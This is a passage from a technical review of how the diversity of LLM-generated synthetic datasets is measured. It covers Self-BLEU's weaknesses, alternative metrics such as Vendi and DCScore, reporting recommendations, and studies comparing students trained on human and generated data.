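The method also depends on its human examples, but even a few help a lot. When Divekar and Durrett used five per class and had the generator write the rest of the examples to search with, the AG News student reached 78 to 80%, compared with 60 to 67% with no human examples.

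*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) takes the rewriting idea further by rewriting each text in an existing dataset to remove unwanted content, such as toxic language. Measured by phrase overlap and distance between embeddings, the rewritten conversations were slightly more diverse than the originals and much more diverse than conversations generated from scratch. This approach suits people who already have data but can't use it as it is.

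CorrSynth needs no documents, but it must read and change the generator's scores for every possible next token before each draw. This rules out models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, which are available only through a company's interface. With an open model, CorrSynth requires little extra computation, because it keeps all the parallel texts and needs no additional passes through the model. Classifier-free guidance with the hybrid settings would need 20 times as many passes for the ten-topic headlines. The strength of the contrast still needs tuning, which Kowshik and colleagues did by trial and error.

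*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) describes a more recent method that also links parallel texts, but through their meaning. A small shared component learns to predict the directions the texts have already taken, and sampling then favours directions it can't predict. With this method, the texts' similarity kept falling as they got longer, whereas with ordinary methods it soon levelled off.

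## What Self-BLEU misses, from tests of diversity measures

Narrow content can hide behind varied wording, as with the fifty imaginary budget stories about one bill. Two invented sets of film reviews put a number on the problem:

| Set | Reviews | Self-BLEU-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One idea | the acting is superb / every performance shines / what a brilliant cast | 0 |
| Three ideas | the acting is superb / the music is superb / the editing is superb | 0.50 |

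All three reviews in the top row praise the acting, but they have no words in common, so their Self-BLEU is the lowest possible. In the bottom row, each review shares three of its four words and one of its three 2-grams with the others, so the score is $\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}}=0.5$. Self-BLEU therefore rates the top row as more diverse, even though the reviews in the bottom row are about different things.

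### One idea in many wordings

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish diversity of content from diversity of wording, which they call form. To test which one a measure detects, they collected sets of texts with controlled diversity and calculated the rank correlation between the measure and the known diversity. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

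For the content test, paid workers wrote five responses to the same prompt, making them as different as possible in content and wording. The same workers then chose one of their responses and reworded it five times without changing its meaning. One prompt was "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The varied set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The reworded set includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Ignoring punctuation, no two responses in either set share a run of three words, so both sets have a Self-BLEU-4 of 0 without smoothing.

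Tevet and Berant did not test Self-BLEU itself, but they tested two close relatives. Distinct-n is the share of a set's n-grams that are different from each other, and n-gram similarity compares the n-gram counts of two texts at a time. They also tested Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into embeddings, and asked other workers to rate the diversity of each set. These are the correlations with content diversity, from 200 sets per task:

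| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| N-gram similarity | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The n-gram measures did better than chance, probably because it is hard to change the content of a text without changing its words. Tevet and Berant also built a harder collection in which distinct-n had no correlation with content. On the replies in that collection, the correlation was still 0.7 for human ratings and 0.6 for Sentence-BERT.

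The order was reversed when language models wrote the sets at temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2 and the measures were tested on how well they tracked temperature. Distinct-n correlated with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, and human ratings at only 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form. That fits the AttrPrompt result, where a higher temperature did little to vary news stories that all covered the same events. If temperature mostly changes form, a new measure's correlation with it is weak evidence that the measure detects variety of meaning.

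In a pilot study, people rated badly written sets as less diverse, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge quality first and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity.

### Text that makes no sense

Incoherent text can also look diverse, as Holtzman and colleagues found when they sampled from GPT-2's full vocabulary. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018), a language model trained on news wrote "If you go at watch crucial characters putting awareness in Washington" at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, it wrote the same sentence about a company's shares every time.

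Because any generator can trade quality for diversity in this way, Caccia and colleagues argue that one quality score and one diversity score per generator are not enough to rank them. They generate text from each generator at a range of temperatures and plot quality against diversity. One generator is better than another only if its quality is higher at every level of diversity. On news text, an ordinary language model beat all the GANs in this comparison.

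Using BLEU as the quality score does not solve the problem. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that a model's sentences had about the same BLEU as real news, one sentence still ended "to make the changes as secret free environment based on competition". To get consistently good sentences, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of the real data.

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tested the scores on real sentences that they had altered. In one test, they removed whole topics, such as fiction, to imitate a generator with mode collapse. Self-BLEU, which they calculated between two samples from the same source, did not detect the loss, but the Fréchet distance did. It compares the average and spread of the embeddings of two collections, so it needs real text for comparison.

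They also trained several generators. Five had a Self-BLEU-4 between 0.207 and 0.226, but people's ratings of the grammar and clarity of their output ranged from 2.78 to 3.49 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for real sentences. But nonsense doesn't always lower Self-BLEU. The GAN with the worst rating, 1.4, produced phrases such as "his sit young woman woman woman" and had a Self-BLEU-4 of 0.34.

### The same sentence shape with new words

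The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", so even their Self-BLEU-2 is 0. But they have the same sequence of parts of speech: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls such a sequence a syntactic template if it recurs often enough in a collection. To find templates, a program labels each word's part of speech and lists the 100 most frequent sequences of a given length, between four and eight labels.

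They compared summaries by nine models with human-written ones in three fields. The table covers templates with six labels.

| Summaries | Human, share with a template | Models, share with a template | Human, templates per word | Models, templates per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 46.4% | 89.2–99.6% | 0.040 | 0.041–0.151 |
| News | 36.0% | 83.2–97.4% | 0.013 | 0.024–0.042 |
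| Medical evidence | 83.3% | 67.0–99.7% | 0.049 | 0.011–0.052 |

The share of texts containing a template exaggerates the difference between models and people, because longer texts have more chances to contain one. The share reaches 98.4% for the original news articles, which people wrote. Counting templates per word is fairer, and by that measure the models' news summaries use them at least about twice as often as human summaries. For film reviews, three of the nine models, including GPT-4o, are barely above the human rate, and for medical evidence most models are below it.

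Looser sampling had almost no effect on these patterns. Shaib and colleagues found a template in 95.8% to 97.8% of film summaries from the open model OLMo-7B at every setting they tried, including greedy decoding. They only tested sampling temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95, so a much higher one might still make a difference.

They also gave OLMo the prompts behind Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts for training language models. Templates appeared in 99.1% of the resulting texts, compared with 82.6% when OLMo continued extracts from ordinary documents. The number of templates per word differed only slightly (0.014 against 0.012).

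These templates seem to come from pretraining, unlike much of the repetition in chat models, which comes from preference training. About three quarters of OLMo's templates were among the 50,000 most common sequences in a large sample of its pretraining data, compared with about a third of other sequences. OLMo had already learned the templates by its first saved version, after 4 billion tokens.

### Longer texts look more repetitive

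*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) tests which diversity scores are worth reporting. Six models each summarised 500 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and another 500 from XSum, a collection with very short human summaries. The researchers calculated nine scores for the models' summaries, the human summaries, the full articles and the articles' first three sentences.

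One score was the compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text. The table gives the results for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, including the compression ratio and Self-BLEU after the researchers cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest one.

| Source | Average words | Compression ratio | Ratio after cutting | Self-BLEU | Self-BLEU after cutting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
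| Human summary | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 0 | 0 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Full article | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 | 0.003 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Flan-T5 | 64 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 0 | 0 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.50 | 2.32 | 0.036 | 0 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

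People wrote all the texts in the top three rows, yet the compression ratio rises with length. At their original lengths, the full articles look more repetitive than the summaries from five of the six models. After the texts are cut, all six models are more repetitive than all three human sources, though GPT-4, Flan-T5 and StableBeluga are only slightly so. The XSum results are less consistent, as GPT-4 and StableBeluga end up slightly less repetitive than the human summaries but more repetitive than the articles.

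Cutting also limits the score to the start of longer texts. Llama 2's ratio rose from 2.54 to 2.96 after cutting, so its summaries probably repeat most at the start, perhaps in a stock opening. Cutting would remove a stock ending from the results. Anyone who later adds a source with shorter texts also has to cut and score everything again.

Length can distort standard Self-BLEU as well, which may be part of why IMDb's long human reviews scored higher than ZeroGen's short ones.

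### Does Self-BLEU add information to other scores?

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting Self-BLEU together with compression ratios and a self-repetition score. To compute the self-repetition score, let $N_i$ be the number of other texts that contain the $i$-th 4-gram of a text. The text's score is $\log\left(1+\sum_i N_i\right)$, and the dataset's score is the average over all its texts.

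The researchers chose these scores based on their correlations. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the other n-gram scores, so reporting those too would add little. Self-repetition correlated only moderately with the rest, and Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with the compression ratio and self-repetition. The researchers take these weak correlations as a sign that Self-BLEU complements the others.

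Self-BLEU seems to correlate weakly with the other scores here mainly because it hardly varies. The paper uses the pairwise version of Self-BLEU, and its values in the table lie between 0 and 0.047, with seven of the nine sources at 0.003 or less. The correlation between Self-BLEU and the compression ratio is about 0.02 across all nine sources, but about 0.78 without Mistral and StableBeluga. The second figure is rough because it comes from only seven sources with heavily rounded scores, but it shows that the weak correlation depends on those two models.

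Those two models may well repeat something that compression misses. Their Self-BLEU drops to 0 when their summaries are cut short, which would make sense if the repetition were a stock phrase near the end. They also stand out on XSum, with scores of 0.044 and 0.046, which probably explains why the paper found an almost perfect correlation between Self-BLEU on the two sets of articles. Still, two unusual models aren't enough to show that Self-BLEU generally adds information.

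The scores are so low partly because every summary is about a different article. In this respect, the test is more like the RLHF experiment's comparison of summaries of different posts than like a dataset with hundreds of texts per label. Lee and colleagues' BLEU code also applies no smoothing by default, which could produce many zeros. Caccia and colleagues got a standard Self-BLEU-4 of 0.38 for real news sentences.

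A smaller comparison in the same paper also gives no sign that the scores carry separate information. People wrote essays of about 370 words either alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human preferences. Self-BLEU was 0.018 for essays written alone, 0.020 for those written with GPT-3 and 0.022 for those written with InstructGPT, and the other four scores ranked the three groups in the same order.

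Standard Self-BLEU, computed within each label, might still complement the other scores. Testing this would require comparing them across many labelled datasets with widely varying Self-BLEU.

### Other measures of diversity

**Distinct-n** is the simplest alternative:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}$$

The three nine-word reviews from the Self-BLEU example contain 12 different 2-grams out of 24, so their distinct-2 is 0.50. Like Self-BLEU, distinct-n detects repeated phrases but misses rewordings. It also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so scores are comparable only between datasets with equal amounts of text.

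**The compression ratio** is the size of the dataset as one long text, divided by its size after compression:

$$\text{compression ratio}=\frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

Compressing the texts is much faster than comparing them in pairs, which would have taken an estimated 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions, depending on the score used. But gzip, the usual program, only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes. If the reviews are about 1,000 characters long, it can't match a review with a copy more than about 32 reviews earlier, so the order of the texts affects the result.

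Replacing each word with its part of speech before compressing the text makes the compression ratio sensitive to sentence structure. In the news experiment, this version detected more differences between human and model summaries than any other score.

**Average embedding similarity**, which Yu and colleagues used for AttrPrompt, can detect rewordings, but averaging can hide clusters of copies. Suppose a set of ten texts consists of five pairs of exact copies, and each pair is unrelated to the others. Of the 45 possible comparisons between two texts, five give a similarity of 1 and the rest give 0, so the average is 0.11. Ten different texts that all have a similarity of 0.11 to each other get the same average.

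**The Vendi score**, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, can tell these two sets apart. It starts with a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ texts, in which each text has a similarity of 1 to itself. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and work like the shares of species in an ecosystem. The score runs from 1 for identical texts to $n$ for completely unrelated ones, so it gives an effective number of different texts. For the five pairs of copies, five eigenvalues are 0.2 and the others are 0, which gives a score of 5.

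Friedman and Dieng found a real case of this among programs that generate molecules. One program was among the most diverse by average similarity but had the lowest Vendi score, because it produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. They also tried the score on photo captions, measuring similarity by n-gram overlap. Five human captions of the same photo scored 4.88 on average, while five captions from beam search scored about three.

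The Vendi score depends on the similarity function it uses, so a version based on n-grams will miss rewordings just as Self-BLEU does. Random noise can also score very high. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions with different sensitivities, and recommends using one that responds strongly to duplicates alongside one that gives more weight to rare items.

**DCScore**, from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, treats every text as its own class and calculates how well a classifier could tell it from the others. With $K_{ij}$ as the similarity between texts $i$ and $j$,

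$$\text{DCScore}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(K_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(K_{ij}/\tau)}$$

A text that resembles no other contributes almost 1 if $\tau$ is small, and a text with one exact copy contributes about one half. With most similarity functions, DCScore is faster to calculate than the Vendi score because it needs no eigenvalues. But it depends heavily on the setting $\tau$, as the ten-text examples show:

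| Ten texts | Average similarity | Vendi | DCScore, τ = 0.1 | DCScore, τ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All unrelated | 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| All slightly similar | 0.11 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Five pairs of copies | 0.11 | 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

DCScore and the Vendi score are both meant to be effective numbers, but they can differ greatly on the same dataset. For AttrPrompt's roughly 6,000 film-review sentences, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report a DCScore of 5,937 and a Vendi score of 11.3. The DCScore suggests that nearly every text is different, but Divekar and Durrett found that AttrPrompt's Self-BLEU on this task was about twice that of human-written text. DCScore and the Vendi score are hard to interpret without a human dataset scored in the same way.

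Adding a second copy of all 6,000 texts left both scores unchanged. This is intentional, since copies add no variety, but reports therefore need to give the dataset's size alongside the score.

The main evidence for DCScore is its correlation of 0.978 to 0.997 with temperature. Distinct-n reached 0.970 to 0.994 on the same datasets, so this test gives little evidence of whether DCScore captures meaning. DCScore also correlated at 0.79 to 0.90 with human rankings, but the ranked datasets again differed in temperature. Unlike DCScore, people tended to ignore openings that all the texts shared.

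**Feature Activation Coverage** measures diversity inside a language model. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, calculate it as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates the model's internal activity into many features. Each feature responds to a particular pattern in the text.
2. Have another language model pick out the features that matter for the task.
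3. Run a large reference collection for the task through the model and list the relevant features that become active. Call this list $F_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Do the same with the generated data to get $F_{\text{gen}}$.

The score is the share of features that the generated data covers:

$$\text{FAC}=\frac{|F_{\text{gen}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}$$

If the reference texts activate 40 relevant features and the generated texts activate 30 of them, coverage is 0.75. New examples can then target the ten missing features. Li and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 synthetic texts written to fill such gaps, and it followed instructions about as well as a model trained on 300,000 texts from an earlier method. The correlation between coverage and the trained models' performance was 0.95.

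Feature Activation Coverage can therefore detect gaps in content that Self-BLEU would miss. But it cannot detect plain repetition, because one text is enough to cover a feature, and adding a thousand near-copies of that text would not lower the score. It also requires access to a model's internal activity and a good reference collection. If the reference texts are narrow, the generated data can be just as narrow and still get full coverage.

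### What to report

The Texygen captions show how much a human score can change the conclusion. Texygen's table had no row for real captions, but Caccia and colleagues give them a Self-BLEU-4 of 0.58. That is almost exactly Texygen's score of 0.583 for the MLE model. Their scores for four of the GANs match Texygen's after rounding, so the scales are probably the same. If so, the MLE model repeated itself about as much as people did, contrary to Texygen's claim that every model was clearly less diverse than the real data. (They also give LeakGAN a score of 0.66, well below Texygen's 0.848, which adds to the doubts about that number.)

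A useful report on a generated dataset would include the following:

1. **Scores for each label.** Follow the within-label procedure from the AttrPrompt section, and give the highest label score as well as the average.
2. **Equal sample sizes.** State the number of texts per label and how much the scores vary between random draws.
3. **Matched length.** Give the average lengths before cutting. If stock endings are a concern, score the last part of each text separately.
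4. **The exact variant.** State whether Self-BLEU is standard or pairwise, the n-gram length, the smoothing method, the tokeniser, and whether the scale runs to 1 or 100.
5. **A human baseline.** Score human-written examples for the same task with the same code and settings.
6. **A measure of meaning.** Average embedding similarity is the easiest to calculate, and the Vendi score is better at revealing clusters of copies. Either way, name the embedding model. People can also rate small sets, but Tevet and Berant found that they struggle with more than ten texts at a time.
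7. **Label correctness.** Have people check a random sample from each label, because a classifier can favour blunt, repetitive texts, as it did with ZeroGen's greedy reviews.

For example, an entry for positive film reviews might look like this, with invented numbers:

| 500 positive reviews, first 50 words of each | Generated | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average words before cutting | 85 | 210 |
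| Standard Self-BLEU-4, method 1 smoothing, NLTK tokens | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Average embedding similarity | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Correct labels in a checked sample of 100 | 97 | 94 |

The embedding similarity suggests that this generator's reviews repeat the same few points in different words, although they would appear as varied as human reviews by Self-BLEU alone. Varying the subjects in the prompt would therefore probably help more than raising the temperature.

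## How generated datasets compare with human ones, and what students learn from them

The most direct way to compare generated and human text is to give models and people the same questions. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, did this with Dolly-15K, a public collection of about 15,000 requests with human-written answers. The requests range from factual questions to creative writing. Twelve models in three size groups wrote new answers:

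- **Small:** Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Falcon3-10B
- **Medium:** Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and Command R+
- **Large:** Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3

Each Llama model answered all 13,500 training questions, and the other three models in its group each answered a quarter of them. The models received the question and one general instruction, "You are a helpful assistant." They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Because the prompt changed with every answer, this setup should produce much less repetition than a single label-conditioned prompt.

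| Measure | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 78.5 | 243.2 |
| Lexical diversity, 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU-3) | 89.15 | 79.60 |
| Diversity of meaning, 1 − average cosine similarity | 0.9713 | 0.9507 |

The lexical scores correspond to a Self-BLEU-3 of about 0.11 for people and 0.20 for models. (The twelve models' individual scores average 81.5, not 79.60, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.)

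It isn't clear what this gap measures. Schaffelder and Gatt describe the score in the main text as overlap between different answers, but in the appendix they label the same numbers as diversity within individual answers. For the models they trained, they later report scores of 73 to 81 within answers and 52 to 62 between answers. The scores in the table fit the first range much better, so the appendix is probably right. If it is, the gap means that a model's answer repeats its own phrases more than a person's does, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is three times as long.

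The gap in meaning is only 0.02, but two random answers in this dataset usually respond to unrelated questions, so nearly all pairs score close to 1. As with the AttrPrompt news stories, an average over unrelated pairs can hide a lot of repetition within each topic.

Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how fast the vocabulary grows, using Heaps' law:

$$V(n)=K\,n^{\beta}$$

$V(n)$ is the number of different words in the first $n$ tokens, and a smaller $\beta$ means that new words become rarer faster as the text gets longer. The human answers had a $\beta$ of 0.618, and the models' values lay between 0.531 and 0.576. By the fitted curves, 10,000 tokens contain about 3,700 different words in the human answers and 3,800 in those of Llama-3.1-405B. A million tokens contain about 64,000 in the human answers and 43,000 in Llama's.

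This comparison favours people, because a million tokens cover nearly all the questions in the human data but only about a third in Llama's. Over all 13,500 questions, the same curves give roughly 66,000 different words for people and 81,000 for Llama. Llama uses fewer new words per token, but it writes so much more that its dataset has the larger vocabulary.

### The gap depends on the task

*JAPAGEN* reports scores for human and generated datasets on six Japanese tasks. The generator, gpt-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 1.2, wrote 25,000 examples per class, five at a time. The students were BERT models. Self-BLEU is on a scale of 0 to 100. A classifier trained on human data checked the labels.

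| Task | Self-BLEU, human | Self-BLEU, generated | Correct labels, generated | Student, human data | Student, generated data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product reviews | 40.5 | 91.7 | 99.97% | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 43.1 | 84.3 | 60.8% | 78.5 | 34.4 |
| News topics | 63.0 | 79.9 | 49.8% | 95.8 | 57.4 |
| Grammatical or not | 56.7 | 65.8 | 66.3% | 40.6 | 18.2 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 72.9 | 74.9 | – | 87.5 | 72.5 |
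| Inference | 72.9 | 70.0 | 35.1% | 90.2 | 46.5 |

(The student scores are accuracies, except for grammar and similarity, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.)

Many of the generated product reviews were close to "this product is good" or "this product is bad". The tweets repeatedly mentioned masks and hand washing. For the similarity and inference tasks, generated and human texts were about equally repetitive, mainly because the human texts were also very repetitive. The human texts are captions of everyday photographs, and such collections often include several captions of the same picture.

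Students trained on more repetitive data didn't consistently lose more points. The inference data was slightly less repetitive than the human data, yet its student lost 44 points because only 35.1% of the labels were correct, about what random labels would give with three classes. The reviews were by far the most repetitive, but almost all their labels were correct, and their student lost 18 points.

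In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) had 173 American students write down what came to mind about five cities, including Las Vegas and Nashville, and complete sentences about a good or bad trip there. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 for the same number of responses, using five prompts and five temperatures.

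The researchers did not use Self-BLEU but other measures, including normalised entropy, which is 1 if a set of responses uses every word in its vocabulary equally often and lower if a few words dominate. They compared people with each model at two settings, one plain and one designed for variety. People had the highest normalised entropy on both sentence tasks and came second to Gemini at a temperature of 1.8 on word association. But they were average on another measure, the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same, because they used a broad vocabulary but often mentioned the same few things about a city.

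Gemini ranked first largely because it invented compound adjectives. It described cities as "wallet-emptying", "gumbo-scented" and "bachelorette-packed", and France and Albinsson conclude that this produced varied words rather than varied topics. A word count would treat "wallet-emptying" and "wallet-draining" as different, although both mean that the city is expensive.

The prompt mattered at least as much as the temperature. Asking the models to be creative and to think about a city's sights and events increased entropy by about 1.0 bit, while raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.8 increased it by about 0.7.

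Iglesias, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy*, generated short Spanish reports of psychiatric emergency visits. Each prompt named one of 94 diagnostic codes, included ten real reports and asked for ten new ones. Self-BLEU was 0.120 for Qwen 3.5, 0.134 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.234 for OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3.

The paper gives no Self-BLEU for the real reports, so these scores look excellent but can't be compared with a human baseline. The real reports average only 48 characters, so many contain few or no 4-grams. There are ten generated reports per code, so nearly all the references for each report concern other diagnoses. Copying the real examples would not necessarily raise the score, since a model that repeated all ten would look as varied as the doctors who wrote them. OpenBioLLM's reports were nearly identical in meaning to a real one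 in 10.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% for Qwen. Iglesias and colleagues did not train a student model on the data, so its value for training is unknown.

### How human is the human dataset?

A human dataset is not automatically a good standard. People who write hundreds of examples for pay under the same instructions develop habits too. The captions in JAPAGEN show how repetitive human text can be, and syntactic templates were also common in human-written medical summaries.

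Recent datasets collected from people may also contain text written by language models. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from paid online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Among those with more than five years' experience of such work, 60% had. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite earlier estimates that about a third of workers use language models for writing tasks.

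Of the 44 researchers who noticed such answers, about a third had become suspicious because different workers sent in very similar ones. Six of the 44 kept the answers in the dataset without marking them. A human baseline built this way would probably look more repetitive than real human writing, which would make a generated dataset look better by comparison. Datasets from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 largely avoid this problem. A few respondents were less worried, arguing that paid online workers had never produced very good data.

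### One teacher, four teachers or people

Schaffelder and Gatt then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on three versions of the Dolly answers. In the single-source version, all the answers came from one Llama model. In the multi-source version, four models of similar size each supplied a quarter of the answers. The third version used the original human answers. All three versions had the same questions and the same number of examples.

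Their main measure was perplexity on about 1,500 human-written answers that the models had not seen:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The table covers teachers of the same size as the student, and also gives the lexical diversity between the answers each trained model wrote.

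| Source of the training answers | 8B, perplexity | 8B, diversity of output | 70B, perplexity | 70B, diversity of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 8.33 | 55.1 | 5.94 | 58.4 |
| One Llama model | 11.04 | 53.7 | 5.86 | 55.1 |
| Four models | 6.88 | 53.0 | 4.42 | 58.9 |
| People | 4.34 | 52.1 | 3.68 | 61.5 |

Training the 8B model on its own answers made it clearly worse at predicting human text, while training it on answers from four models made it better. The 70B model hardly changed after training on its own answers, but it also improved with answers from four models. Human answers worked best for both, which is expected because the test answers come from the same collection.

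The diversity of the output is less consistent. The 70B model follows the expected order, with the least varied output after training on one source and the most varied after training on human answers. For the 8B model, the order is reversed, and training on human answers produced the least varied output. These scores come from samples of 100 answers, and none of the changes from the untrained models was statistically significant. Differences in meaning weren't significant either.

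The source of the training data also affected how strongly the models preferred their own writing. When Schaffelder and Gatt asked them to choose between summaries of news articles, the original 8B model preferred its own summaries by a margin of 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. The margin was 0.19 after single-source training, 0.16 after multi-source training, and about zero after training on human answers.

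Diversity may not explain the multi-source results. The single source was always a Llama model, and in each size group Llama had the lowest lexical diversity of the four. Schaffelder and Gatt didn't test a dataset with only Gemma's answers, for example, which might have worked as well as the mixture. They say they can't separate diversity from the other effects of combining models with different styles and training.

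### Does less diversity make a worse student?

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suggest that varied style keeps a student model from learning accidental links between style and label. For example, if a generator always writes cancellations politely and complaints curtly, the student can learn to recognise politeness instead of cancellations, and will then misclassify a rude cancellation request.

Several studies have found that student models trained on more diverse data perform better. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) used between 0.1% and 10% of an existing collection of school maths problems to generate variants, then trained Llama-3.2-1B on the variants. Their measured diversity correlated with the student's performance. But a dataset generated from more human problems also contains more human subject matter, so the students may have done better because their training data covered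 more of the test, rather than because it was more varied.

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) separates global diversity, which spreads examples over a whole subject area, from local diversity, which varies the examples within one part of it. Using either kind alone gave uneven results, but using both improved the student on every dataset and at every size. The plain baseline gained the least from additional data. Filtering out examples judged incorrect helped on some datasets but not others.

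A cleaner test would vary diversity while keeping the number of examples and the share of correct labels the same. Chung and colleagues came close with their corrected GPT-3 datasets, where students trained on the more diverse data performed much better.

In a smaller comparison of this kind, JAPAGEN added a random word from a hand-made list of relevant words to each prompt for its reviews. Self-BLEU fell from 91.7 to 85.0, label correctness stayed at almost 100%, and the student's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.2%. This is what one would expect if repetition had been lowering the student's accuracy. However, accuracy varied by five or six points between training runs, so with five runs per dataset, the gain is only about one and a half standard errors. The added words also made the vocabulary more like that of the human reviews. The same change did not help on four of the other five tasks.

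The most systematic experiment is by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*. They built seven versions of two generated datasets, each with a different level of diversity but the same number of examples:

- **Questions about long texts** (32,291 examples). To lower diversity, they replaced some of the questions about each text with paraphrases, which ask the same thing in other words and keep the same answer.
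- **Five-sentence stories** (30,000 examples). Each prompt included a random topic, and they lowered diversity by drawing from a shorter list of topics.

They measured diversity with distinct-5. They then trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama models (1 billion and 8 billion) as students, and scored each by its loss on human-written test data.

In the main experiment, the loss generally fell as diversity rose on both tasks. But every generated dataset gave worse results than the human one, even the story datasets that were more diverse than the human stories. Zhu, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the generated and human texts, which they measured with KL divergence (0 for identical distributions). It was never above 0.011 for the questions, but for the stories it was 2.45 in the least diverse version and 3.02 in the most diverse, so the added topics made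 the dataset more diverse but also moved it further from the human stories.

When Zhu, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with different dataset sizes, the result for the questions changed. The smallest student got worse as question diversity increased, while the 1-billion-parameter student first improved and then got worse. The researchers think that small models already struggle with long texts and that varied questions make the task harder still. So the effect of diversity depends on the student as well as on the data. The researchers did not measure label correctness, although paraphrasing a question shouldn't change it much.

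Removing near-copies is not enough to match human data. Lago and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to sort film-review sentences into five classes, using their filtered datasets, which were as large as the human one.

| Training data | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on Yelp restaurant reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 43.0% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.7% | 38.9% |
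| Qwen-3 8B | 40.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 38.3% | 44.1% |

A random third of the human data still gave 54.2%, well above any of the full generated datasets.

Lago and colleagues looked for the reason in training dynamics, which means following each example through training. An example counts as easy if the model assigns a high probability to the correct label throughout. Most of the generated reviews were easier than the human ones. Easy human examples were still useful, and the easiest third of the human data gave an accuracy of 56.5%. The easiest thirds of the generated datasets gave between 17.6% and 38.6%. (The lowest figure probably comes from a student that failed to learn and gave every review the same label, so single runs here can mislead.)

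This fits the idea that many generated examples teach the student the same obvious signals. Even after filtering, the datasets may repeat ideas in different words. The labels are another possible cause, because a model may apply the label "somewhat negative" differently from the people who labelled the test data.

### When repetitive data is good enough

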